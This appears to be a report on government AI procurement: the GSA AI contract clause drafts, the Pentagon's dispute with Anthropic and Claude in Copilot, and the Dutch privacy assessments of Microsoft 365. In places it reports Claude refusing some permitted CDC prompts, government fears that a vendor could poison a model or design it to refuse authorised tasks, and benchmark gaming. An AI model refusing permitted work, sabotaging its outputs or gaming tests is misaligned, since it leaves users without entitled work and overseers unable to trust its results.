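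In March GSA also asked contractors to use reasonable efforts to let agencies try a new model alongside the old one before the old one was withdrawn. The trial would last at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one, and the June draft kept both periods, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) describes the final clause as combining notice, access to the new model and testing by the buyer, and recommends that private companies copy it. The combination makes sense because notice is of little use if the agency cannot compare the two models in time to object.

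Keeping the old and new versions available together may be hard inside an office suite. A developer that sells a model directly can keep the old version running for a month, but Microsoft would have to keep two versions of Copilot working with the same files, permissions and programs. A vendor could fairly argue that reasonable efforts do not require this for every minor update. Even with access to both versions, an agency that started designing its tests on the first day might not finish them within a 15-day period.

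### Tests with the government's own questions

The March draft let the government use its own benchmarks to test a system at any time. Contractors had to provide tools for running the tests automatically, but the government could keep the questions secret so that a developer could not train its model to pass the tests. The final clause keeps the government's right to run automated assessments of bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses.

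In March GSA wanted to test the system as government users receive it. This matters for Copilot because Microsoft gives the underlying model instructions, finds documents for it and filters its answers. A model could do well when tested alone and still give poor answers in Copilot if the search found an outdated policy.

The size of the test affects what an agency can prove. Suppose Copilot answers 94 of 100 factual questions correctly before an update and 90 after it. That drop could easily be due to chance. A drop from 940 to 900 on a test of 1,000 questions is very unlikely to be due to chance. An agency that wants to enforce the word "materially" should therefore agree beforehand on the number of questions and how large a drop counts as material.

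### Disclosure and incident reports

In June GSA wanted contractors to disclose every language model "used or made available" in performing a contract, normally within 120 days of starting work. The Coalition asked it to remove "or made available", because a company might otherwise have to list every AI tool on its staff's computers. For an assistant like Copilot, which offers models from more than one supplier, the broader wording would let an agency learn which models its data might go to.

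GSA's March draft also required a system to summarise the steps it took to answer a question. The summary had to show which model the system had chosen and why, and to link to the sources it had used. An official could then check whether a statement in a draft briefing came from the department's own records or from a website. The Coalition said that contractors using another company's model could not force that company to disclose that much detail.

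Agencies could also request documents on a model's decision-making, known biases and test methods. But GSA asked only for "existing commercial documentation", so a developer that had never tested for a problem would not have to do so. In June, GSA added an exception for trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

Both drafts required contractors to report a security incident within 72 hours, give daily updates until they had resolved it, and keep the relevant logs for at least 90 days. The June draft applied the same 72-hour limit to any known breach of the clause. The Coalition said this would flood officials with reports of missed paperwork, and GSA narrowed the reporting duty to material violations.

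The Coalition also noticed that GSA had borrowed its definition of an incident from federal cybersecurity law and had not defined an AI incident. A contractor would have to report a fault in an assistant that let staff read confidential files, but probably not a court case the assistant invented in a legal memo, unless an update had made such errors more common.

### What the vendor may forbid

In March GSA published a draft clause that would give the government a licence to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose". Under the draft, a system could not refuse a request because of the discretionary policies of the contractor or its suppliers. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) noted that the draft came just after the government's public break with Anthropic.

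The ban on refusals was limited because GSA did not require contractors to retrain a model or change its weights, the numerical values learned during training. Microsoft could have complied by removing its own filters and instructions from Copilot. If OpenAI had trained the model to decline certain requests, Copilot would still have declined them.

GSA removed the ban in June, according to Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*. GSA also narrowed the licence. Another trade group, the Professional Services Council, welcomed that change and the stronger protection of contractors' intellectual property (PSC, 2026). Vendors thus recovered much of their control over permitted uses. However, the final clause overrides conflicting terms of service, including those that a user accepts by clicking a button, so a vendor cannot use its standard terms to cancel what it has agreed with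 GSA.

### The unbiased AI principles

President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, required agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". GSA wrote both into its March draft. The first is that a model must be truthful when a user wants facts or analysis. This includes putting historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first and acknowledging uncertainty. The second is that a model must be a neutral, nonpartisan tool that does not favour "ideological dogmas", and GSA gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. The draft barred contractors from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers.

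The administration argued that agencies need reliable answers and that some developers had sacrificed accuracy to social aims. The order's examples included an image generator that had changed the race or sex of historical figures. A government has good reason to object to that in a tool that writes its briefings, but it is hard to write a contract term that would cover such a case without giving officials power over every answer they dislike.

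OMB's memo M-26-04 relies mainly on documents to show compliance, but GSA's drafts added tests and financial penalties. The March draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to follow the principles, while the June draft required them to "ensure" that a model followed them. The June draft also dropped the example of diversity, equity and inclusion and listed ways a contractor might introduce bias, including its choice of training data and the instructions it gives the model. If an agency ended a contract because the contractor had not fixed a violation, the contractor would owe the reasonable cost of decommissioning the system.

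The Coalition objected that no language model can guarantee true answers, because all of them sometimes invent facts. It called "neutral" and "nonpartisan" subjective terms that different contracting officers would apply differently, and asked for criteria that a contractor could test. It also said that a company should not pay for bias that came from another company's training.

Truthfulness is easier to test than neutrality, because an agency can check it with questions that have settled answers. To test neutrality, the agency could ask a model to make the best case for a tariff and then the best case against it, and compare how often the model refuses or adds warnings. The agency would still have to choose the pairs of questions and decide how much difference to allow, and people with different politics would choose differently. But if the contract set out the questions and the limit,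 a vendor would have a definite standard to meet.

GSA dropped most of the neutrality term and did not replace it with a measurable one. The final text calls for contractors to use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" a model for accuracy and objectivity. That is an odd promise for a reseller, which neither designs nor trains the model and may not configure it. Its efforts would consist mostly of choosing suppliers and asking them for evidence.

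Tillipman responded to the change with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). She said the revision showed how unworkable the requirement was, though the president's order still applied and limited what GSA could change. GSA has removed the principles from the clause, but contractors must still provide documents about them on request.

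Civil liberties groups had a different worry from the vendors. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Upturn and the Center for Democracy & Technology had criticised the principles in a joint letter. Corynne McSherry, the foundation's legal director, supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She feared that officials could use it to reject a company whose model's views they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the new wording still left officials some room to pressure a vendor, but much less than before.

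That risk exists with any behaviour term that officials can interpret freely. A published test would reduce it, because a vendor could show that its model had passed. But GSA's March draft let the government keep its benchmarks secret, which protects them from gaming but makes the results harder for a vendor to challenge. An independent evaluator could largely solve both the gaming problem and the difficulty of challenging results by keeping the questions secret and publishing the scoring rules.

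### Who gave way

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI embedded in common commercial products | Outside the definition of an AI system | Exempt | Document and productivity tools included if the model is a material feature |
| Truthfulness | "Commercial efforts" | Absolute duty | "Reasonable efforts" on accuracy |
| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" | Absolute duty | Most of the duty removed, but the government may test for it |
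| Suspending use | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs | No cap | Contracting officer sets a cap | Cap of 25% of the affected order |
| Suppliers bound by the clause | Any that provide, operate or license the AI | Those in four named roles | Those that handle government data |

Companies won most of the arguments about liability and model behaviour. GSA kept its power to test and suspend, and it extended the clause to office assistants against the Coalition's wishes. For an agency that uses Copilot, the final clause is broader than the June draft but sets weaker requirements for the model.

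Microsoft's requests are known only in outline. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Microsoft, like Palantir and Nvidia, was particularly concerned about third-party and open-source models. Microsoft had also signed a letter from more than 230 companies defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. GSA partly addressed that concern by not requiring contractors to pass foreign-control requirements down to open-source components or to models that publish their code, data and weights. Models that publish only their weights do not get this exception. Microsoft declined to comment on the final text.

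Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments, had asked GSA to withdraw the rule. It argued that GSA had no independent authority to write a government-wide rule and that the terms did not fit ordinary commercial practice, but GSA went ahead. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, another industry group, saw many improvements in the final clause but thought parts of it could still keep technology companies out of the federal market.

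Some companies had warned that they might sell to agencies outside GSA's contracts. This limits how much GSA can demand, since a vendor that agencies can't do without may be able to sell to them another way. A small AI company that needs the Schedule to reach federal customers has less choice, so a strict clause could constrain Microsoft's challengers more than Microsoft.

### Reaching the company that made the model

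The flow-down terms determine whether the clause reaches Microsoft and its model suppliers, and GSA changed those terms in each version. In March it made the contractor responsible for every other company involved in the AI. In June it assigned duties to developers, system operators, system integrators and service providers. A contractor could show that it had met its own obligations by passing the requirements on to these companies or getting written statements that they had met them.

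The Coalition said neither method would work, because the major model companies do not negotiate their standard terms and will not write statements for individual contracts. It asked GSA to accept published security reports and certificates instead. Nvidia was concerned that a company that publishes a model for anyone to download may have no relationship with the government. "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," wrote Bruce Andrews, Nvidia's external affairs chief.

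GSA adopted that principle. Under the final text, the clause flows down only to subcontractors that handle government data. The contractor must use best efforts to vet them, and it shows compliance through flow-downs, statements from subcontractors and records of its own checks.

This makes sense for protecting data, but it can leave out the company with the most influence over how an assistant behaves. If Microsoft runs a supplier's model on its own computers and the supplier never receives the agency's data, the clause would apply to Microsoft, but the supplier that trained the model might owe the agency nothing under it. The agency would then have to rely on whatever Microsoft could promise about the model.

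### What a suite vendor can promise

Microsoft cannot make promises about how a supplier trained its model or what data it used unless the supplier tells Microsoft and agrees to take responsibility for the answer. But Microsoft controls the instructions that Copilot gives the model, the search for documents, the filters and the choice of supplier. Even the Coalition accepted that a company building on someone else's model can document its own instructions, check its document search and sample the model's answers.

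Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform company responsible for "every aspect" of how another company's AI behaves. That objection is strong against an absolute duty of truthfulness, but much weaker against a promise about a measured result. A carmaker that buys its brakes from a supplier still guarantees the car will stop, because it can test the brakes and recover its losses if they fail. Microsoft could likewise promise that Copilot will correctly answer at least 92 percent of an agreed set of questions, and test each new model before agencies receive it.

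The promise need not cost the vendor much. A hypothetical one-year Copilot order for 10,000 users would cost $3.6 million at the list price of $30 per user per month. If Microsoft agreed to refund 25 percent when the model failed the test, a failure would cost it $900,000. With a 5 percent chance of failure, the expected cost would be $45,000, or about 38 cents per user per month. Microsoft would also have to pay for the testing, and it might worry about thousands of customers claiming refunds for the same fault. But if a vendor refused even at that price, the agency would learn something about how confident the vendor was in its product.

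A reseller could not sensibly make the same promise without Microsoft's backing. To avoid this problem, the Coalition suggested that GSA negotiate government terms directly with the main model companies and publish a list of those that had agreed. Resellers would then not have to ask OpenAI for terms they had no power to obtain. GSA already negotiates with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over their own products. Those agreements would help Copilot users only if they also covered the companies' models inside other vendors' software.

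### When the model fails but the suite has to stay

If an agency's assistant fails a test, the agency can suspend it and keep using Word and email. GSA strengthened this option in the final clause by no longer requiring the agency to resume use once the contractor has fixed the problem. But suspension puts little pressure on the contractor if the agency keeps paying, so the two should agree beforehand on whether the agency owes the fee during a suspension.

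The agency's bargaining power also depends on how it bought Copilot. If the hypothetical agency pays $3.6 million a year for Copilot as a separate add-on, it can threaten to stop buying it. On the OneGov figures, dropping Copilot after the free year might save only $1.40 million over the next two years, because the agency could also lose its discount on G5. G7 includes Copilot, so the agency would have to move users to a cheaper package to stop paying for it, which its agreement might not allow before renewal.

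An agency can claim decommissioning costs only after ending the contract or order for cause, so they are a last resort. For the $3.6 million Copilot order, the 25 percent cap comes to $900,000, which may well cover the cost of shutting down an assistant. If the agency had put G5 and Copilot in one 36-month order worth $20.72 million, the cap would be $5.18 million, but the agency might have to give up its office suite to claim the money. Moving to another suite could cost $6 million, as in the earlier example. Much of that would go on retraining staff and setting up the replacement, and a contractor could argue that these are not decommissioning costs.

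Ordering Copilot separately therefore reduces the most the agency can claim, but it makes a threat to cancel more believable because the agency can end that order without losing its email. The agency would also benefit from keeping a second assistant available through one of the usage-priced OneGov deals.

If the model failed the test, the agency could ask Microsoft to switch Copilot to the other supplier's model instead of giving it up. That model would have to pass the same test, and both the agency and the supplier would have to accept the terms under which government staff could use it.

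## Claude inside Copilot and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the first half of 2026, an American agency unhappy with OpenAI's model could not switch Copilot to Anthropic's Claude, because Microsoft did not offer Claude in its US government clouds. Most of its commercial customers had Claude by default. In February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop two limits on how the Defense Department could use Claude. The order did not affect Copilot in the government clouds, since Claude was not available there. But a companion order to military contractors could have removed Claude from Copilot for customers worldwide.

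### How Claude entered Copilot

Microsoft's March 2026 announcement about Claude extended a service that had begun on 24 September 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced then that OpenAI's models would continue to power Copilot, but that customers could choose Claude in Researcher, an agent for longer research tasks, and in Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents. An administrator had to opt in first. Microsoft told administrators in a notice that the Claude models were a preview and ran outside Microsoft's own systems, under Anthropic's terms.

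For a few months, a customer that wanted Claude in Copilot had to accept Anthropic's commercial terms and data processing agreement. Microsoft ended this in January 2026 by making Anthropic a subprocessor, a company that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf. According to Microsoft's documentation, its product terms and data protection addendum now apply to Claude in Copilot. The new arrangement is simpler for a public body, which can hold one company responsible for the whole product, but it also removed the customer's only contract with Anthropic.

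Microsoft reversed the default at the same time, so most commercial customers had Claude unless an administrator turned it off. Users could select it in Researcher and in Excel's agent mode, and people building agents in Copilot Studio could choose it for each agent. In the main Copilot app, an indicator shows when Claude is in use.

The choice of model also affects where documents go. OpenAI's models run in Microsoft's Azure cloud, but Copilot sends data for Claude to Anthropic's servers in Amazon or Google data centres, mostly in the United States, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Microsoft's published list of subprocessors includes Anthropic, and customers can subscribe to notices of changes. The list identifies who may handle their data, but it doesn't give an agency enough information to predict how a new model will behave.

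### What administrators could switch off

| Customers | Claude in Copilot by mid-2026 | What an administrator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Most commercial customers | On by default | Turn it off |
| EU, UK and the EFTA countries, such as Norway | Main setting off by default, but a separate one for Excel and PowerPoint on for newer accounts | Change each setting separately |
| US government clouds | Not available | Nothing, because there was no setting |

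The European and British settings for Claude are easy to misread. Microsoft left the main setting off in these regions, where Claude falls outside its commitment to process European customers' data in Europe. It then created a separate setting for Excel and PowerPoint. In a notice reproduced in itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*, Microsoft told customers that Claude would be available in those programs from 4 May 2026 unless they changed the separate setting. According to Microsoft's documentation, that setting is on by default for organisations with accounts created after 25 March 2026, and changing it does not change the main one.

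Microsoft (2026) announced that Claude would be off by default for editing in Word in the same regions. The IT company Everywan identifies three separate settings in *Three settings decide whether Claude processes your documents in Copilot*. A British department that had left the main setting off would therefore have needed to check the others before telling staff that Claude never processed their spreadsheets.

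Australian agencies, by contrast, risked getting a second model supplier they had not asked for. Microsoft planned to turn Claude on for commercial accounts from 7 January 2026 and was working to exclude government customers. In *Data access*, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, advised agencies to disable Claude themselves in the meantime. This protected only agencies whose administrators acted on the advice.

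Microsoft cited a lack of FedRAMP certification as the reason for leaving Claude out of the US government clouds. Claude had received FedRAMP High authorisation in June 2025, but approval for Claude on one company's cloud would not automatically allow Copilot to send an agency's files to Anthropic.

### Who shapes the assistant's behaviour

Anthropic has the first layer of control over Claude in Copilot. Judge Rita Lin described its methods in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and intentions. In the commercial version, it also runs safeguards that detect activity it considers harmful and sometimes intervene. Its usage policy sets out what customers may do with the model.

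Microsoft's instructions, document search and filters come next. The agency's administrators have the narrowest controls. They can choose who gets Copilot, restrict its access to files and, outside the government clouds, turn Claude off.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ran into the first layer in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. The court order does not describe the prompts, but a question about a dangerous pathogen raises less concern when it comes from a public health laboratory than from an anonymous member of the public. Anthropic worked with the government and partner companies to make the model usable for the CDC's work. An agency with the same problem in Copilot would have to take it to Microsoft, which might need Anthropic's help.

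Anthropic had much less control over Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national security agencies. Monitoring in Claude Gov recorded risk scores but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The limits at the centre of the dispute were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on the Defense Department or seeing how the department used the model.

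### The limits Anthropic would not drop

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Defense Department got Claude Gov through other companies' platforms, and in July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

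In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" by its staff and contractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. GSA proposed a similar term for civilian agencies in March.

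Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If so, a promise to stay within the law protects people less than it seems to. Amodei said Anthropic set the limits because of what it knew about how its models fail, not to second-guess the military. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

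The department argued that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military uses a tool, and that no company should have "veto power". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, defended the department on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He argued that a company may decline the government's business, but that reserving control over lawful uses of a mission-critical product creates too much operational uncertainty.

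Waiting for a company's permission during an attack would be a serious problem and a good reason for the military to buy from someone else. Hegseth told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. But the risk of such a delay does not explain why the rest of the government, or companies that sell to the military, should stop dealing with Anthropic.

### From ultimatum to ban

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats seem inconsistent because they treat the same company as both essential and too dangerous to use, and Lin later counted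 this against the government.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, and the department's chief information officer then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

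Many civilian agencies acted within days. GSA suspended Claude on its USAi testing service, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to the model. The Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks. State Department staff received instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor. One of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

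### Whether Anthropic might sabotage its own model

Michael gave the department's reasons for the designation in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be relying on a "black box" controlled by a hostile company. As evidence of hostility, he cited Anthropic's insistence on its limits, its supposed demand for a role in operational decisions, and its statements to the press.

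In court, the government no longer relied on the risk that Anthropic would interfere during an operation. Neither side disputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down Claude once it was on the department's systems. The government argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" the next version before delivering it. This is a more plausible worry, because nobody can inspect a model and list everything it will do. But the department and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

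The government argued that it could not trust Anthropic to keep its models sound, partly because of how the company had behaved during the negotiations. Lin pointed out that Anthropic had passed an 18-month security vetting with its limits in place. She also noted that, on the government's theory, accepting the department's terms would not have spared Anthropic the designation, because a company willing to sabotage its model could still do so after signing a contract that allowed all lawful uses.

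This is a strong objection, though a supplier's stated views are still some evidence of what it might do. The government could reasonably prefer a supplier that accepted its plans. But to justify the designation, it needed some reason to expect sabotage, and it had only an open disagreement about contract terms.

Some of the evidence that helped Anthropic in court doesn't apply to customers who use Claude in Copilot, because they don't hold a fixed copy of the model on their own systems. Claude runs on Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic could in principle change or withdraw it, subject to its contract with Microsoft. Customers may also have no chance to test a new version before their staff start using it.

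### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. In California, Lin blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to forbid military contractors to deal with the company. The evidence included an email Michael sent Amodei the day after the formal designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal. Lin left the department free to choose another supplier.

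The other case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and went directly to the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. In April the court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the risk of interfering with the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

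On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the department. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the majority held the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk in its information systems, whether its own staff or its contractors had put it there. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

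The two rulings differ on more than the wording of two laws, because the D.C. Circuit found no constitutional violation either. It deferred to the military on security risks, as courts often do. Lin focused on what officials said and did at the time, and concluded that security was not their real reason. Her account fits the timing better, since the government's records showed no concern about supply chain risk before the dispute became public.

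On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it.

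For now, the Defense Department can keep Claude out of its systems, and it has stopped using Anthropic's products. Civilian agencies can buy Claude again. GSA, which had suspended it within hours of Trump's order, agreed on the 40 percent discount with Anthropic eight months later. The administration did not seem to have a single view of the company. In early September, shortly after the commerce secretary described Anthropic and Trump as "in tune", Michael said the designation still stood, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026).

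### What happened to Claude in Microsoft's products

On 5 March Microsoft said its lawyers had studied the designation and concluded that Claude could stay in Microsoft 365, GitHub (its platform for programmers) and AI Foundry (its service for building AI applications) for every customer except the Defense Department. Google and Amazon also kept Claude on their clouds for work outside defence. All three companies gave their assurances through spokespeople rather than in published statements, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*.

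Microsoft's announcement changed nothing for Copilot in the government clouds, because neither the Defense Department's environment nor those for civilian agencies included Claude. According to Microsoft's documentation, civilian agencies could not use Claude in Copilot, though an official who knew only the press statement might have thought they could. FedRAMP had kept Claude out of federal copies of Copilot before Trump or Hegseth acted. The removals that Lin described involved direct access to Claude, shared AI platforms and subcontracts, not Copilot.

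If Microsoft had already added Claude to the government clouds, agencies would have found Claude harder to remove than a separate product. A firewall can block an employee's computer from connecting to Anthropic's website. But when the employee uses Claude in Copilot, the computer connects to Microsoft, whose servers send the request to Anthropic, so the agency's firewall would probably detect only ordinary Microsoft traffic. To comply with Trump's order, the agency would have needed a setting from Microsoft to turn Claude off and some way to confirm that it worked.

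Military contractors using the commercial version had more reason to worry, because many had Claude by default. Amodei said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. On that reading, an engineer who used Claude in Copilot to prepare slides for the Air Force might break the rule, but a colleague using it to write an advertisement would not.

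One of the two laws exempts equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to a contract, and that exemption might well cover ordinary office software. But the department's chief information officer had told its offices that the ban applied to all defence industry contracts. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members faced a "compliance crisis" over products containing work done with Anthropic's models. A cautious contractor could turn Claude off in Copilot, but would find it harder to decide what to do about documents that Claude had already helped to write.

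Hegseth's announcement of 27 February was much broader than the formal designation. Taken literally, its ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic would have forced Microsoft, which does business with the military, to choose between its defence contracts and its agreement with Anthropic. If Microsoft had kept the defence contracts, a British council or an Australian bank could have lost Claude in Copilot because of a dispute over American weapons. Microsoft instead acted on the narrower designation, and Lin later held that Hegseth had no authority to impose the wider ban.

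The D.C. Circuit's ruling could still affect which models Microsoft offers. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, argued that the court had widened the meaning of a supply chain risk and left contractors uncertain. If refusing a contract term can help get a supplier labeled a security risk, an office suite vendor with military customers has a reason to prefer model suppliers that accept every term. Its civilian customers would then have fewer models to choose from.

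### Easier to change models, harder to leave Microsoft

Having two model suppliers makes Copilot less vulnerable to the loss of either. When Microsoft first offered Claude in Copilot Studio, agents built on Claude would switch automatically to an OpenAI model if an administrator disabled it, according to The AI Track's *Microsoft Adds Anthropic AI Models to Copilot 365, Expanding Beyond OpenAI*. Some contractors outside Microsoft's suite had also avoided depending on a single supplier of language models. Lockheed Martin expected the designation to have little effect for that reason, Fortune (2026) reported.

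Changing models can still cause problems. Microsoft warns that some features may stop working without Claude, and an agent that follows its instructions well on one model may do worse on another. Suppose the agency with 10,000 users and a 36-month contract had to spend $180,000 to test and adjust its agents after changing models. That comes to 50 cents per user per month, compared with $16.67 for leaving the suite. The model supplier could worsen its terms only slightly before the agency would do better to change models, while Microsoft could worsen its own terms by as much as before.

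The agency may not benefit much from competition between models. If Anthropic offered Microsoft a lower price to win work from OpenAI, Microsoft could keep the saving and charge the same $30 for Copilot. Microsoft could also choose a cheaper model that suited most customers but was worse at the agency's work. The agents the agency builds in Copilot Studio still tie it to Microsoft, even if those agents can easily switch models.

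The agency also loses the chance to bargain over what the model may do. The Defense Department had a large agreement with Anthropic and three months of direct correspondence with its chief executive, and it persuaded the company to give up most of its restrictions. A department that gets Claude through Copilot has no such agreement or contact. If it objects to one of Anthropic's limits, it can ask Microsoft to negotiate or use another model. It has the same options if it wants stricter limits, such as a ban on using the assistant to assess people's political views. It could write that rule for its own staff, but it would need Microsoft's help to build it into the product.

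An agency renewing its office suite could ask Microsoft to let it approve each new model supplier, keep new models off until the agency has tested them, and continue offering models from at least two suppliers. Microsoft's settings already do part of this for many customers. But Microsoft can change a default or merge two settings, as it did when it replaced the first Claude switch and required European customers who had opted in to opt in again. A contract term would be harder to change without the agency's consent.

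## The Dutch and European Union reviews of Microsoft 365

In 2019 the Dutch government got Microsoft to accept new contract terms on data about how officials use Office. European data-protection law made the government responsible for that data, and its investigators had found serious risks under the existing terms. Dutch negotiators used the same method on Copilot from 2024. An EU regulator's orders led to changes in the European Commission's contract by July 2025.

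### How the assessments work

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main EU law on personal data, distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and a processor, which handles it on the controller's behalf. A ministry that subscribes to Microsoft 365 is normally the controller, and Microsoft is its processor.

Microsoft describes a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) as a process for assessing and demonstrating compliance with the GDPR. A controller must carry one out before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. In the assessment, the controller describes which data it will use and why, considers whether all of the data is necessary, rates the risks, and lists measures to reduce them. If a risk is still rated "high" rather than "medium" after those measures, the controller must consult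 the regulator before going ahead, which can delay a purchase.

According to Microsoft's *Data Protection Impact Assessments*, nothing inherent in Office 365 necessarily requires an assessment, because the risk depends on how each customer sets up and uses the software. The customer therefore has to decide whether an assessment is needed and carry it out, but few town councils could investigate Microsoft on their own.

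Two Dutch organisations do this for many others. SLM Rijk, a team in the Ministry of Justice and Security, manages central government's dealings with Microsoft, Google and Amazon. SURF is an IT cooperative with more than 120 members in education and research. According to *Balancing big tech demands, community & values* (Meulenkamp and Kappetijn, 2025), SURF's members choose which products it assesses, and it always publishes the results. The assessments are advisory, so each institution remains responsible for its own decision. SURF's team started work on Copilot in January 2024 with ten employees.

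### Office's diagnostic data

The Dutch government had about 300,000 workstations running Microsoft's software when SLM Rijk commissioned its first assessment of Office. The consultancy Privacy Company did the assessment and published the results in November 2018. It examined diagnostic data, the records that Office sends to Microsoft about how people use the programs.

Office could send Microsoft at least 23,000 types of event, and 20 to 30 of Microsoft's engineering teams worked with the data. Some events included content, such as the subject line of an email or a sentence that someone had translated. Users could not switch off the collection or read the encoded data. Microsoft itself decided how to use the data, which made it more than a processor. Privacy Company found eight high risks.

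In response, Microsoft gave administrators settings to reduce the diagnostic data and released a tool for viewing it. In May 2019 it agreed to act as the government's processor for this data and to use it only to provide and improve the service, keep it up to date, and keep it secure. The new terms ruled out using the data for advertising, profiling or market research.

In July 2019 Privacy Company found no remaining high risks in the desktop programs if administrators chose strict settings, but it still found high risks in the browser and mobile versions. Supply Value's *A critical look at Microsoft Copilot in government environments* also notes that the risks differed between the three versions. A contract was therefore enough only if the software complied with it on every device.

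In November 2019 Microsoft announced new privacy terms for commercial customers worldwide, based on those it had developed with the Dutch ministry. It said it would remain a controller for some business purposes, such as financial reporting, but customers too small to negotiate with Microsoft still gained from the Dutch investigation. A single set of terms is also easier for a vendor to administer than an exception for one country.

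### What testers could see of Copilot

The first Copilot assessment, published in December 2024, covered the paid version that can search an organisation's files and email. Computable reported that the 213-page assessment found four high risks and seven groups of smaller ones. It considered only staff and adult students, because Microsoft does not offer the paid education licence to minors, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now* (2024).

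PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* describes how Privacy Company tested Copilot for the updated 2025 assessment. The testers used Copilot on Windows, on Macs and in a browser while intercepting the network traffic. They found 208 types of telemetry event, which are automatic reports on how the software is running and how people use it.

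Intercepted traffic shows what leaves a user's computer, but not what Microsoft's servers record about the request, how long Microsoft keeps those records, or who reads them. The testers therefore also made access requests under the GDPR, which lets people request a copy of the data that an organisation holds about them. Some fields in the replies were empty, and Microsoft said it did not collect data for those fields. An outsider could check that against the traffic if the data would have come from the user's computer, but not if a server would have generated it.

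The testers also checked Copilot's answers against documents they had given it. In one test they put ten articles in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing program, and asked Copilot about international data transfers. It suggested five recent papers with different titles, but every reference pointed to the same article among the ten. Testers can use this method without Microsoft's cooperation to prove that Copilot makes a certain kind of mistake, but they cannot tell from a few examples how often it happens or whether the model, the search or a filter caused it.

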